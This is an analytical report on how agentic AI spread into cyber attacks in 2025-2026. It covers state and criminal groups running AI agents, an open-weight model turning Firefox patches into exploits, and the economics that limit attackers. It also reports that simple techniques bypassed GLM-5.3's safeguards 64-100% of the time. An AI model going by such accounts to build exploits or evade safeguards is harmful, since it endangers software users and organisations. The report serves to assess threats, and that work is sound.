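In November 2025 Anthropic described how GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used AI agents to do most of the work in its attacks while people made a few decisions. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that this method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". By that account, the method reached criminals and lone activists within ten months.

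Anthropic has examples of the method being used by suspected state groups, people after money and people with political motives. One example from each class is enough to support the claim as worded, but the examples do not show how common the method is within each class, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new. Only 6.5% of the 832 accounts it had banned by March 2026 had used Claude to move through a network, so the method could still be rare in every class.

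The claim also depends on what counts as the same way of working. The Russian-linked GTG-20006 used agents at every stage, but its operators directed them inside victims' networks. The hacktivist who attacked European parties left agents to work for long periods. Both cases qualify if the definition covers any operation that links several stages with agents, but GTG-20006's intrusions are a doubtful example if people can step in only at a few approval points.

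It is also unclear whether the method spread from GTG-1002. In August 2025, before it detected GTG-1002's campaign in September, Anthropic had already published a case of an extortionist who gave Claude general goals. Several groups may have had the same idea once models became good enough, and others may have downloaded public frameworks such as PentAGI, which Anthropic says reproduce much of the same structure. Shared code or written instructions would be better evidence of copying between attackers than similar behaviour is. Anthropic also knew better what to look for after November 2025, which would make the method appear to spread even if its use had not changed.

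Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the broad claim. Investigators at other companies have found criminals in several countries using agents with various models after a break-in. Weekly new installations of ARTEX rose at least ninetyfold between August and early October 2026. Not all of those users were criminals, but the increase shows how quickly a ready-made framework can reach people who could not have built one.

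### From demonstration to crime

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent exploited a substantial part of a small set of known flaws after reading their published descriptions. About two and a half years later, Google's analysts found exploit_agent doing similar work against real websites, starting from patches instead of descriptions. The actual delay may be shorter, because an earlier criminal system could have gone unnoticed.

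For an individual flaw, the delay can be only days, as it was with PaperCut's print-management software. The attackers in that case probably built their own exploits with language models, so the researchers' earlier exploits may not have sped them up.

Researchers have less of a lead over attackers when they use models that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. No provider's safeguards interfered. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed per version.

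The $1,000 figure leaves out more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues first spent on research. With that included, the six successes cost at least $17,000 each. The researchers describe their set-up as mimicking an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person would not normally have that budget. A similar sum spent on attacking Google Chrome produced no success. Most of the money went on discovering what worked, so a second attacker who obtained the finished set-up might need only the $1,000. A leak or sale of the set-up could therefore spread this ability much faster than better models would.

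### What holds attackers back

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud, and most criminals would have to rent similar machines or use a copy hosted by someone else, both of which leave records. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the earlier performance of leading models within a year. That estimate uses general tests, but it suggests that an attacker who uses only a home computer may have to wait longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured.

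Developers can also delay publication. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners earlier access. Baptista and Chen report that the company added safeguards by screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model.

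In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tests of building exploits. Z.ai's two-week delay was probably its only precaution that did much to slow attackers who run the model themselves.

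Secrecy slows the spread of the most valuable methods. GTG-10007 kept its working exploits in a private collection, and a spy service has even more reason not to share. Others then have to repeat the work, unless they find the methods on an exposed server. Attackers also need enough skill to notice when an agent is wrong, which the operator behind Jadepuffer apparently failed to do.

Attackers need other people to turn access into money. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy of access brokers, payment channels and markets for attack tools. Saxe argues that no single task is the main constraint on this economy, but that private agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. The evidence so far is mixed. The agent attacks on cryptocurrency businesses through ARTEX made no money, while the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates already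 had a way to extort their victims and used agents to reach more of them. Agents seem to help established criminal businesses soonest.

### Forecasts and what happened

In a 2025 assessment, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats through 2027. As Koch summarises it, the NCSC also expected attackers to exploit flaws sooner after they were disclosed. In the near term, it expected only the most skilled attackers to get the "full potential" out of frontier AI, while a wider group adapted commercial and open-source models.

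The direction of this forecast was right. British officials have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and exploit_agent automated the process of turning a patch into a break-in. The wider group did adapt existing models and tools. The forecast about highly capable actors is harder to judge because nobody has defined the "full potential" of frontier AI. A group that included two undergraduates produced possible zero-days, which suggests that useful vulnerability research spread further than the forecast implied. But Anthropic found no malicious cyber use of its strongest models.

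Koch's timetable for 2026 to 2028 was partly too slow. Koch expected capable attackers to use AI for vulnerability research and exploit development in 18 to 36 months, but Anthropic's cases from before September 2026 already included both. Koch also expected criminal services to start packaging whole agent workflows in that period, but free open-source frameworks already offer something similar.

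AISI's estimates of how far open models lag behind the leaders have proved more accurate than its estimates of how fast the leaders improve. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, that implied that open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between September and November. GLM-5.3 arrived at the end of August with comparable exploit-building skills, though it scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed in November. By contrast, AISI's eight-month doubling time for the leaders' task length implied 2.8-fold growth in a year, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives 5.9-fold growth.

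Predictions about the damage are harder to check. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects warnings from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it, and Anthropic wrote that the effects of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". In early October, over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that little had changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understated the cost and hard work ahead.

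A month was too short a test, because attackers need time to build frameworks and find victims. The quiet after GLM-5.3's release is also weak evidence about the effects of a leak in April, since defenders had used the months in between to fix at least some flaws. Still, the most alarming warnings have not come true. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies working hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down, and the known attacks mostly fit the first description. Even the agent attacks on Swiss critical infrastructure caused no major outage.

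The NCSC has since made a forecast that is easier to test. According to Martin, it thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed ones during 2027. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, which completes Zero Energy, in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. With a lag of 14 months, the longest Epoch AI has recorded for Chinese models, it would arrive in November 2027.
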